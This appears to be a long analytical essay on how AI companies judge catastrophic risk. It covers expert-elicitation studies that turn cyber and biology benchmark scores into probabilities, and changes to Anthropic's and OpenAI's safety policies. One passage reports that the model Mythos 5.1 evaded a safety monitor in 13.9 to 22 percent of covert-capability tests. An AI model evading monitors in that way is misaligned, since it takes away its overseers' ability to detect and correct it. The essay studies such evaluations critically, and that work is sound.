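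An exercise on crop disease is harder to reconcile with the determination. Two specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

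That is close to what the threshold describes, though the exercise was small. Two of the five teams were specialists, and they would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, so even a clear win for them would have been weak evidence. Also, nobody tried out the plans that the participants produced.

Anthropic based its determination mainly on the model's weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas, made overoptimistic plans, sometimes misreported what papers had found, and presented guesses as estimates. People who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into later work. This is a good reason to think the model cannot replace a specialist for a team of amateurs. It is less reassuring about a well-funded team, which might have enough expertise to catch most errors and lack only one kind of specialist.

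Most of the experts had also used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained not to refuse. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, which would make the released model look less capable than it is, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, which go beyond those on its weaker models. This precaution reduces the harm that could result if the determination is wrong, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

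### Conceding an objection without changing the rating

Mowshowitz complains that in the August report, Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection and then reaches the same conclusion as before. In the passage on covert capabilities, for example, Anthropic accepts that much of its case depends on a claim that might be wrong, but still thinks the case probably supports "very low".

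Anthropic again kept the rating in its update for Mythos 5.1. This was the first model to beat the earlier Claude Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of covert capabilities, and on one of them it succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often. Anthropic noted that it now used a stronger model as its monitor. Mythos 5.1 got past the new monitor 22 percent of the time when it did not reason first and 13.9 percent when it did, while Mythos Preview had got past the old monitor 15 percent of the time in both settings. Anthropic concluded that its claim was not significantly weaker. It also acknowledged that the evidence about Mythos 5.1's behaviour was somewhat weaker, because staff had used the model for less time than they had used Mythos 5 before the August report.

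Each of these judgments may be right, and a rating as broad as "low" should not change with every setback. The complaint is also not entirely fair, since Anthropic raised the misalignment rating when its own arguments did not require it and publicly corrected the February weapons rating. But readers cannot tell whether a conceded objection doubled Anthropic's estimate of the risk or left it unchanged, because the rating is the same either way.

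### Words or numbers

Mowshowitz found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" and would have been inclined to call the misalignment risk medium. Anthropic's use of the words has varied. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models. In June, two months before it announced the move up to "low", Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that its assessment "remains that risk is low". The June wording was probably just loose, but it is hard to be sure without definitions.

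People read such words very differently. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that his office had written in 1951 of a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Official definitions also differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10 percent, while US intelligence agencies use it for 5 to 20 percent.

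There are still good reasons to describe risk in words rather than numbers. A number can make a guess look like a measurement, and people who disagree about a number may agree on a word. Anthropic wrote that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the dangers of automated research.

The company did publish estimates for novel weapons. It put the chance that a given actor tries to develop such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for one actor. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold spread, which would be consistent with about ten actors who might try.

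Even so, the range is more useful than the word "low", because people can argue with it. Mowshowitz thought the estimated chance of use was far too low and pointed out that a risk of 2 percent per decade would already be very serious. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a narrower estimate, that one specific improvement in AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 percent.

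Anthropic could also keep terms such as "very low" and print a numerical range beside each one. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). Readers misjudged the panel's probability terms even when they could look up the definitions, but came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared in the sentence. Printed ranges would have shown the size of Anthropic's August change. Without them, the move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimated risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

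## Experiments that ask experts to turn benchmark scores into probabilities

Staff at AI companies usually decide through discussion what a benchmark score means for the chance of real harm, and they publish their conclusion in words. Some researchers have tried to get numbers instead through expert elicitation, a structured method in which they tell a panel of experts what a model can do in a test and ask how likely a harmful event would then be.

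### A hacking benchmark and the chance of making malware

The research organisation SaferAI published an early experiment of this kind in March 2025. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or money. The researchers split this attack into six parts and asked a panel of experts about only one, the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put that chance at 25 percent without AI, and the panel started from this figure.

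The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, to describe a model's ability. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. The researchers chose five tasks, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to assume that it was the hardest task the model could reliably solve and that the criminals had full access to the model.

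The researchers invited 20 people from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. That left seven usable estimates for the two easiest tasks, including some from people who had to leave early, and five for the rest.

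The researchers split the experts into two groups, separating people from the same organisation. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss the estimates within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise them. The researchers averaged the revised estimates and fitted a curve through them. This procedure follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts hold a discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach a consensus.

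The researchers published each expert's estimates, which average as follows:

| Human time for the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 raised the criminals' chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model that could master Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. But for the hardest task, none of the five experts' final estimates fell within the second range. Two said 38 percent, and the others said 70, 70 and 75. The range reflects uncertainty about the average of two opposed views.

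Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the tasks were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. It also thought few people know how to use a model well for such work. A company that wanted stronger safeguards for any model that doubled the criminals' chance of success to 50 percent would add them under group A's estimate but not under group B's. More puzzles of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because the groups agreed about what the model could do in the test but not about what that meant outside it. The researchers recommend tests that come closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials.

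### From one step to a whole attack

In December 2025 SaferAI published a method for estimating the total harm from a scenario. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break a deliberate attack down into four factors:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attack has several steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one did. This partly avoids the mistake of treating related probabilities as independent.

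The researchers first estimate every parameter for a world without useful AI, mostly from historical data, and ask a specialist to check the figures. They tested one specialist by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, although they tested only one person.

Next, they match each parameter to the benchmark whose tasks resemble it most, and choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty to represent five levels of ability. For every parameter at every level, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts first make these estimates alone, then discuss their reasons in a session led by superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), and finally revise their estimates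 alone.

The researchers combine the experts' estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals, from which the researchers can estimate, for example, a 10 percent chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. A company or regulator could compare that estimate with a limit set in advance.

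### A worked example with ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers used a human panel for only one of them, in which gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten parameters and five levels of ability, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists with different backgrounds.

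The researchers assumed that without AI, ten such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt. That makes 128 successful attacks a year. Each one costs the victim an average of about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom, since about 30 percent of victims pay a ransom of about $550,000. The total damage is about $104 million a year, but the researchers get $102 million because they round the cost per attack down.

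The simulated experts then estimated the parameters for two levels of AI. The lower one represents the best models of autumn 2025. The higher one represents a model that has mastered both Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Their most likely values give these totals if each gang still makes 200 attempts:

| | No AI | Best models of autumn 2025 | Model that masters both benchmarks |
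|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Damage per year | $104 million | $240 million | $472 million |

The chance of success combines the chances of nine steps, and better benchmark scores affect some of these much more than others. From the lower to the higher level of AI, the chance of getting into the company's network rises from 66 to 77 percent, and the chance of gaining administrator-like privileges rises from 76 to 82 percent. The chance of moving from one machine to another hardly changes, going from 70 to 71 percent.

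In the last column, the number of gangs is about 1.8 times what it was without AI, the chance of success 2.2 times and the damage per attack 1.2 times. None of these increases is dramatic, but together they multiply the yearly damage by about 4.5. A company that judged each ability separately could easily miss this combined effect. The method's true result would probably be even higher, because in one of SaferAI's ransomware models, attempts per gang rise substantially once AI masters BountyBench.

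The totals are very uncertain. For the most capable model, the simulated experts' 90 percent range for the number of gangs runs from about 5 to 64. With everything else in the last column unchanged, yearly damage could range from $137 million to $1.7 billion. One human expert argued that technical skill is not what keeps people out of this business. Newcomers had to deposit one bitcoin to join LockBit, a well-known ransomware operation, and AI does not remove that obstacle.

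### Where the calculation can go wrong

The human experts predicted a much larger increase in damage than the experts simulated by a language model, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two panels gave similar probabilities, with the simulated experts within 6 percent of the human ones on average. They differed mainly on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. A company could therefore get a very different result by replacing people with a language model, even if most of the individual estimates were similar.

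The simulation can also produce changes in estimated risk that have little to do with AI. In two of the nine scenarios, the total estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to 2025 AI models. The simulated experts thought that unreliable tools might slow skilled attackers down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for the case without AI. The original ranges included a small chance of very high values, and removing that chance lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

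Turning a real model's score into one of the five levels introduces another error. The panel imagines a model that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at harder ones, but on BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 found the flaws in five tasks that Murray and colleagues had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added these ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks from the easiest task upwards, stopping before the total passed 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated o3 as a model that could solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14 tasks, and the other three it solved were much harder.

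The cyber scenarios also leave out safeguards and any improvement in defences. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model. If safeguards stopped nine in ten gangs from benefiting from the most capable model, the added damage in the example would fall from $368 million a year to about $37 million. Companies could then express the remaining risk in dollars, but they would need a credible estimate of how often attackers get past the safeguards.

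The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. For now, the method is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. In the ransomware case, better evidence about how many new gangs would form would reduce uncertainty far more than another test of a model's ability to move between machines.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

Experts can base a forecast about ransomware on thousands of past attacks, but they have much less evidence for one about biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. In what it called the largest study of its kind, the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records about the chance that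 people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent. The researchers then asked for new estimates under 13 assumptions about what AI might be able to do by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

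*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, also reports how much the experts expected countermeasures to lower the risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if companies also kept their model weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

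Most participants thought that AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. Shortly after the survey, the institute and SecureBio tested o3 and found that AI had already done so by April 2025. These participants were wrong by at least five years about something researchers could have measured almost immediately. Their forecast of the risk from such a model might still be right, but the error suggests that many of them had an outdated idea of what current models could do.

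The 1.5 percent can include the effect of expected AI progress as well as any danger from the tested ability. Someone who learns that AI will reach a level years earlier than expected may raise their forecast for 2028 partly because they now expect even better models by then. It therefore doesn't follow that the risk became 1.5 percent once o3 passed the test.

A later survey suggests that experts did not raise their estimates fivefold. Parry and colleagues began surveying forecasters about the laboratory trial of novices after o3 had matched the virologists. Their panel of 77 also gave a median of 0.3 percent for a human-caused outbreak in 2028, even though the definition included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000 people. The panels were different, so this is not a direct test, but if the first panel's conditional forecast had been a good guide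 to how experts would react, the second panel's estimate should have been closer to 1.5 percent.

The second panel also reacted less strongly to a hypothetical laboratory result than the first had to a written test. Parry and colleagues asked the panel for its forecast if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent without it. The median rose only to 0.7 percent. This is odd, because a fivefold improvement in the laboratory is much more direct evidence of danger than good answers to written questions. The two panels were closer on extreme cases. The second put the risk at 1.3 percent if half the novices completed the tasks, and the first put it at 1.25 percent if half of non-experts could make influenza.

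### Whether discussion makes experts more accurate

In the Cybench workshop, discussion reduced disagreement within each group but did little to bring the two groups closer. For the task that took humans about four hours, group A's estimates went from 40, 55 and 60 percent to 55, 60 and 60 after five minutes of discussion, while group B's went from 32 and 35 percent to 33 and 33. The gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have seen near-agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy.

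Agreement can even make an average less reliable. Suppose that each expert's error has a typical size (standard deviation) of s, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The typical error of the average of n experts is then:

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If each expert's estimate has a typical error of s, the average of nine estimates with independent errors has a typical error of one-third of s. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average's typical error is about three-quarters of s, and adding more experts can't reduce it below about 0.71 of s. Discussion helps if it corrects individual mistakes, but hurts if everyone adopts the same mistaken argument from the most persuasive person.

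According to the workshop paper, studies of the IDEA protocol on other subjects have found that discussion improves accuracy. It may have done so in the workshop, where one expert first gave 75 percent for the easiest task, far above everyone else, and changed this to 30 percent after the discussion. But nobody could check whether the revised forecasts of harm in the AI risk studies were closer to the truth, because the true values are unknown.

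Parry and colleagues could check their panel's forecasts against the results of the laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 40 percent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16 percent. The actual figure was 5.2 percent. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but there is no sign that specialists forecast more accurately.

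After learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts, 65 members of that panel answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their estimates of the risk under different trial results also moved noticeably closer together. In this case the panel had real evidence to agree about, but the survey cannot separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of seeing other members' forecasts.

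Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. Among the nine experts on the ransomware panel, the correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some took little account of how unusual their views were. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value.

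### Scores that no panel considered

The main practical advantage of these methods is that a company can reuse the results. A panel needs weeks or months to assess one scenario, which is too slow if companies release several models in a quarter. But once the panel has assigned a probability to each level of ability, the company only has to test a new model and look up the matching probability.

This works only within the range of scores that the panel considered. The hardest task in the Cybench workshop took people five and a half hours. A straight line through the last two averages would put the criminals' chance of success at 100 percent for a model that could solve tasks that take people about 11.5 hours, and at 187 percent for the benchmark's hardest task, which took 24 hours. A curve that levels off would avoid probabilities above 100 percent, but its shape would come from the researcher's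 choice of formula, not from the experts' beliefs.

Once a benchmark is saturated, every model that solves all its tasks gets the same probability. A company would need a new panel of experts each time it moved to a harder benchmark, which could be often because abilities double every few months on some measures.

Asking experts directly about a model more capable than any that exists is better than extending a curve, because experts can at least think about what such a model would change. But their answers become less certain the further the questions go from what they know. On the ransomware panel, experts disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder, and they also assigned a higher probability to extreme damage.

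### Testing forecasts of things that almost never happen

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and catastrophes are too rare for that. If the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 97 percent. If the yearly chance is 1.5 percent, the chance of ten years without one is still 86 percent. A decade without such an epidemic is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate and barely helps to decide between the two. Even at 1.5 percent a year, it would take about 200 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

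Researchers can instead test the forecasts that lead up to the final one. Murray and colleagues propose recording predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, and comparing their risk models with data from security companies. Such a comparison is realistic for ransomware. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly totals hardly change, part of the model is wrong. The comparison would still be difficult because AI models, criminals and defenders all change at the same time.

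The epidemic forecasts depend on several such intermediate predictions, two of which have now been tested. Experts expected AI to do well on the virology test much later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. The first mistake would make people underestimate the danger, and the second would make them overestimate it. An estimate that contains both might be close to the truth by luck, but it would be a poor guide to what happens when models improve.

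Parry and colleagues also looked at whether forecasters who did well on the testable questions gave different estimates of outbreak risk, which nobody can test. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median risk of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole panel. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. A company could give more weight to forecasters with good records, but it still would not know which end of that range is right.

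### How close companies have come

Murray and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that companies' frameworks set thresholds for model capabilities rather than for the risk itself. The companies' published accounts of their decisions on Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra do not include an expert panel's estimate of the probability of harm given the model's scores. It is unclear whether any company has used such an estimate in another published decision or privately.

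AI companies have used parts of this method. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set pass marks for its biology tests, Google DeepMind had specialists estimate the cost of each phase of past cyberattacks, and Anthropic published ranges for the chance that someone develops and uses a novel weapon. None of these gives outsiders a list like the Cybench workshop's, which shows what each expert thought a given level of ability would change, both before and after hearing the other experts.

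A company could have experts produce such a list and still make the decision itself. It could ask two panels that do not talk to each other, so that agreement between them would be stronger evidence, and have them consider scores well above those of its current models. If it published the individual estimates before testing its next model, readers could check whether its determination matched the experts' estimates for those scores.

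## Checks on self-serving judgment: rule changes, dissent and audits

AI companies judge their own models, and they usually earn more if they find a model safe enough to release. This incentive can lead even honest people into motivated reasoning, weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of how motives bias judgment in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments. Kunda concluded that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them, and that they don't notice their wishes influencing which facts they remember and which rules of reasoning they apply. Motives should therefore matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, so they are more likely to affect how people judge a model that scores close to a pass mark than one that fails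 nearly every question.

### What motivated reasoning predicts

People check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez had students test themselves for a made-up enzyme condition with a paper strip that never changed colour. Students who believed an unchanged strip was bad news took longer to accept the result and repeated the test more often than students who believed it was good news.

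A company could mislead itself without faking anything if it repeated only the tests with alarming results, even if it had a good technical reason for each repeat. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If the company accepts every reassuring result but repeats an alarming one up to twice, the chance of clearing a dangerous model rises to 27 percent (1 − 0.9³).

People also adjust their standards to fit the answer they prefer. In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), people assessing candidates for police chief rated formal education as more important when a male candidate had it. The bias disappeared when they committed to their criteria before learning the candidate's sex, which is a good argument for publishing pass marks before testing a model.

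Some of the companies' decisions fit these predictions. Anthropic followed up only with the surveyed staff whose answers implied more risk, and Google redefined its weapons alert just after a model had set it off. But Anthropic and OpenAI also both put stronger safeguards on models when they could have argued that the evidence did not require them, which does not fit the predictions.

### Telling self-serving changes from honest ones

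A company that writes rules for technology that does not exist yet will get some of them wrong, and it will often discover this when it first has to apply them. Honest companies will therefore also change rules close to a threshold, so the timing of a change is weak evidence that it is self-serving. For example, an outsider might start out thinking there is a 25 percent chance that a company's revisions are self-serving. If a self-serving company would loosen a burdensome rule at the last minute 80 percent of the time, and an honest one 40 percent of the time, seeing such a change should raise the outsider's estimate only to 40 percent.

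A more informative question is whether the company's reason for changing a rule would have been just as good if the test results had been different. Other useful evidence is whether the company announced the change clearly and whether it ever tightens its rules when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this delay probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The delay is evidence that Anthropic does not always talk itself into the profitable answer. But Amodei chose the examples himself,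 in reply to a critic, so they do not show how often Anthropic decided the other way.

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which makes it possible to compare the ones that loosened the rules with the ones that tightened them:

| Date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after six months of improvements to a trained model, up from three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing, and no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | A new threshold for AI research. Written reports on capabilities and safeguards, with internal criticism and outside advice |
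| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | None |
| February 2026 | No implied promise to pause. The strongest security measures become recommendations for the industry | Regular Risk Reports, a public list of safety goals, and outside review in some cases |

Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules that could delay a model and added rules about explaining its decisions. These changes could be self-serving, or Anthropic could have learned that its original rules were unrealistic.

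### Anthropic's rules before Claude Opus 4

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. Under the old ASL-3 standard, the only insiders Anthropic didn't have to defend against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new standard also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and every insider under a state's control, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model's weights.

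Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons comes mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought people were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the employees who could steal the weights were too few to affect the risk much. But a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model. The argument also did not depend on anything Anthropic had just learned, so the company could have made the change months earlier.

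Some people at Anthropic thought ASL-3 required protection even against technical staff with authorised access to the weights, while others thought the standard was lower, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, considers the higher standard unrealistic in the time available. On this account, Anthropic settled a real ambiguity, but it did so just before the deadline and in favour of the version it could meet.

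Critics focused more on a promise about the next level. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of breaking this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the company had also promised that, before training an ASL-3 model, it would define the tests that would give warning of ASL-4.

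Anthropic had dropped the promise on March 31, about seven weeks before the release. It said that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so defining each level's tests in advance would add needless complexity. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But before dropping the promise, Anthropic had already warned that its next model might well need ASL-3, so it knew it could soon have to keep the promise.

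Tests chosen in advance would have helped outsiders trust Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Obsolete found that Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not clearly flag it in the main version history. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it can change its policy whenever it likes, because its board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

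### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the risk after safeguards as medium or lower, and it had no clause about rivals. The April 2025 version added one, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a rival's risky release. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and must share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

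OpenAI added the clause three months before it first rated a model High, so it was not trying to get a particular model released. It reasoned that a rival's careless release would raise the overall risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

This reasoning depends on the two models being equally useful to an attacker. Suppose the rival's model gives attackers a 2 percent chance of success and OpenAI's would give them 3 percent. If OpenAI dropped its safeguards, successful attacks could rise by half. OpenAI would have to estimate this difference from the same kind of noisy tests it uses for its other decisions, while a competitor was gaining customers.

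A requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also weak if the rival has almost no safeguards. If several companies adopted such a clause, each could reduce its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

Anthropic's older policies had a similar clause. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed this if another developer was merely on track to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI's clause is narrower than that version because OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done. GovAI warned that using Anthropic's clause would have given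 Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when this was false.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to a different change in the April 2025 framework. OpenAI had dropped its general requirement to safety-test fine-tuned versions of its models, and Adler pointed out that the company's list of changes did not mention this. He thought dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it, but he wanted OpenAI to be open about dropping it.

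In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but GPT-6 Astra reached that level while the 2025 version was still in force. So OpenAI at least did not rewrite the definition to avoid the rating.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company dropped this promise in February 2026 and now commits to delays only in limited circumstances that depend on its competitors.

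Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity" where it could not show that the risk was either low or high, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

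Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, which suggests that no single test result prompted it. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the necessary security ready by then without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. Anthropic therefore removed the promise when it could see that keeping it might require such drastic steps. Nine months later, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold, so under that policy the company might have had to pause or use its escape clause.

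Anthropic has a serious answer to the charge of motivated reasoning, which is that its old rules encouraged it. GovAI explains that crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Karnofsky also felt that the company's risk assessments were under "distortive pressure".

The formula for when to act on a small probability shows how strong this pressure could be. In the example where missing a danger was 20 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the point at which to act was about 5 percent. But the company pays the whole cost of the safeguards, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the company bears only a tenth of that harm, missing a danger is only twice as bad for it as adding needless safeguards, so its own interests favour acting only above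 about 33 percent (1/(1 + 2)). If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold cost the company a tenth as much, that point would fall back to about 5 percent (0.1/(0.1 + 2)).

Milder consequences for the company can therefore make it more honest about danger. They are usually milder because the company has to do less, though, so an honest declaration also protects people less. Anthropic hopes that frank Risk Reports will persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own experience since 2023 gives little reason to expect this.

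Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a commitment, and that some of them no longer trusted AI companies' safety commitments at all. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying that the Responsible Scaling Policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold the company to it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression.

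GovAI's researchers also disliked the change at first. They later thought it was better for the company to admit the limits of a promise than to leave in place one it would not follow, and they welcomed the new reports. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

Karnofsky argues that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but that rigid ones can bind a company to rules that turn out to be bad for safety. This is a good argument against fixing every detail in advance, but a weaker one against fixing how the details may change, for instance by requiring a 60-day wait before a looser rule takes effect. Anthropic instead revised its policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and again in July.

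### Who can object inside a company

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible violations of the policy to any of several recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who have regular clearance, so they can object if the public version is misleading.

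OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework and promises to investigate them. Employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though the company may withhold highly sensitive details.

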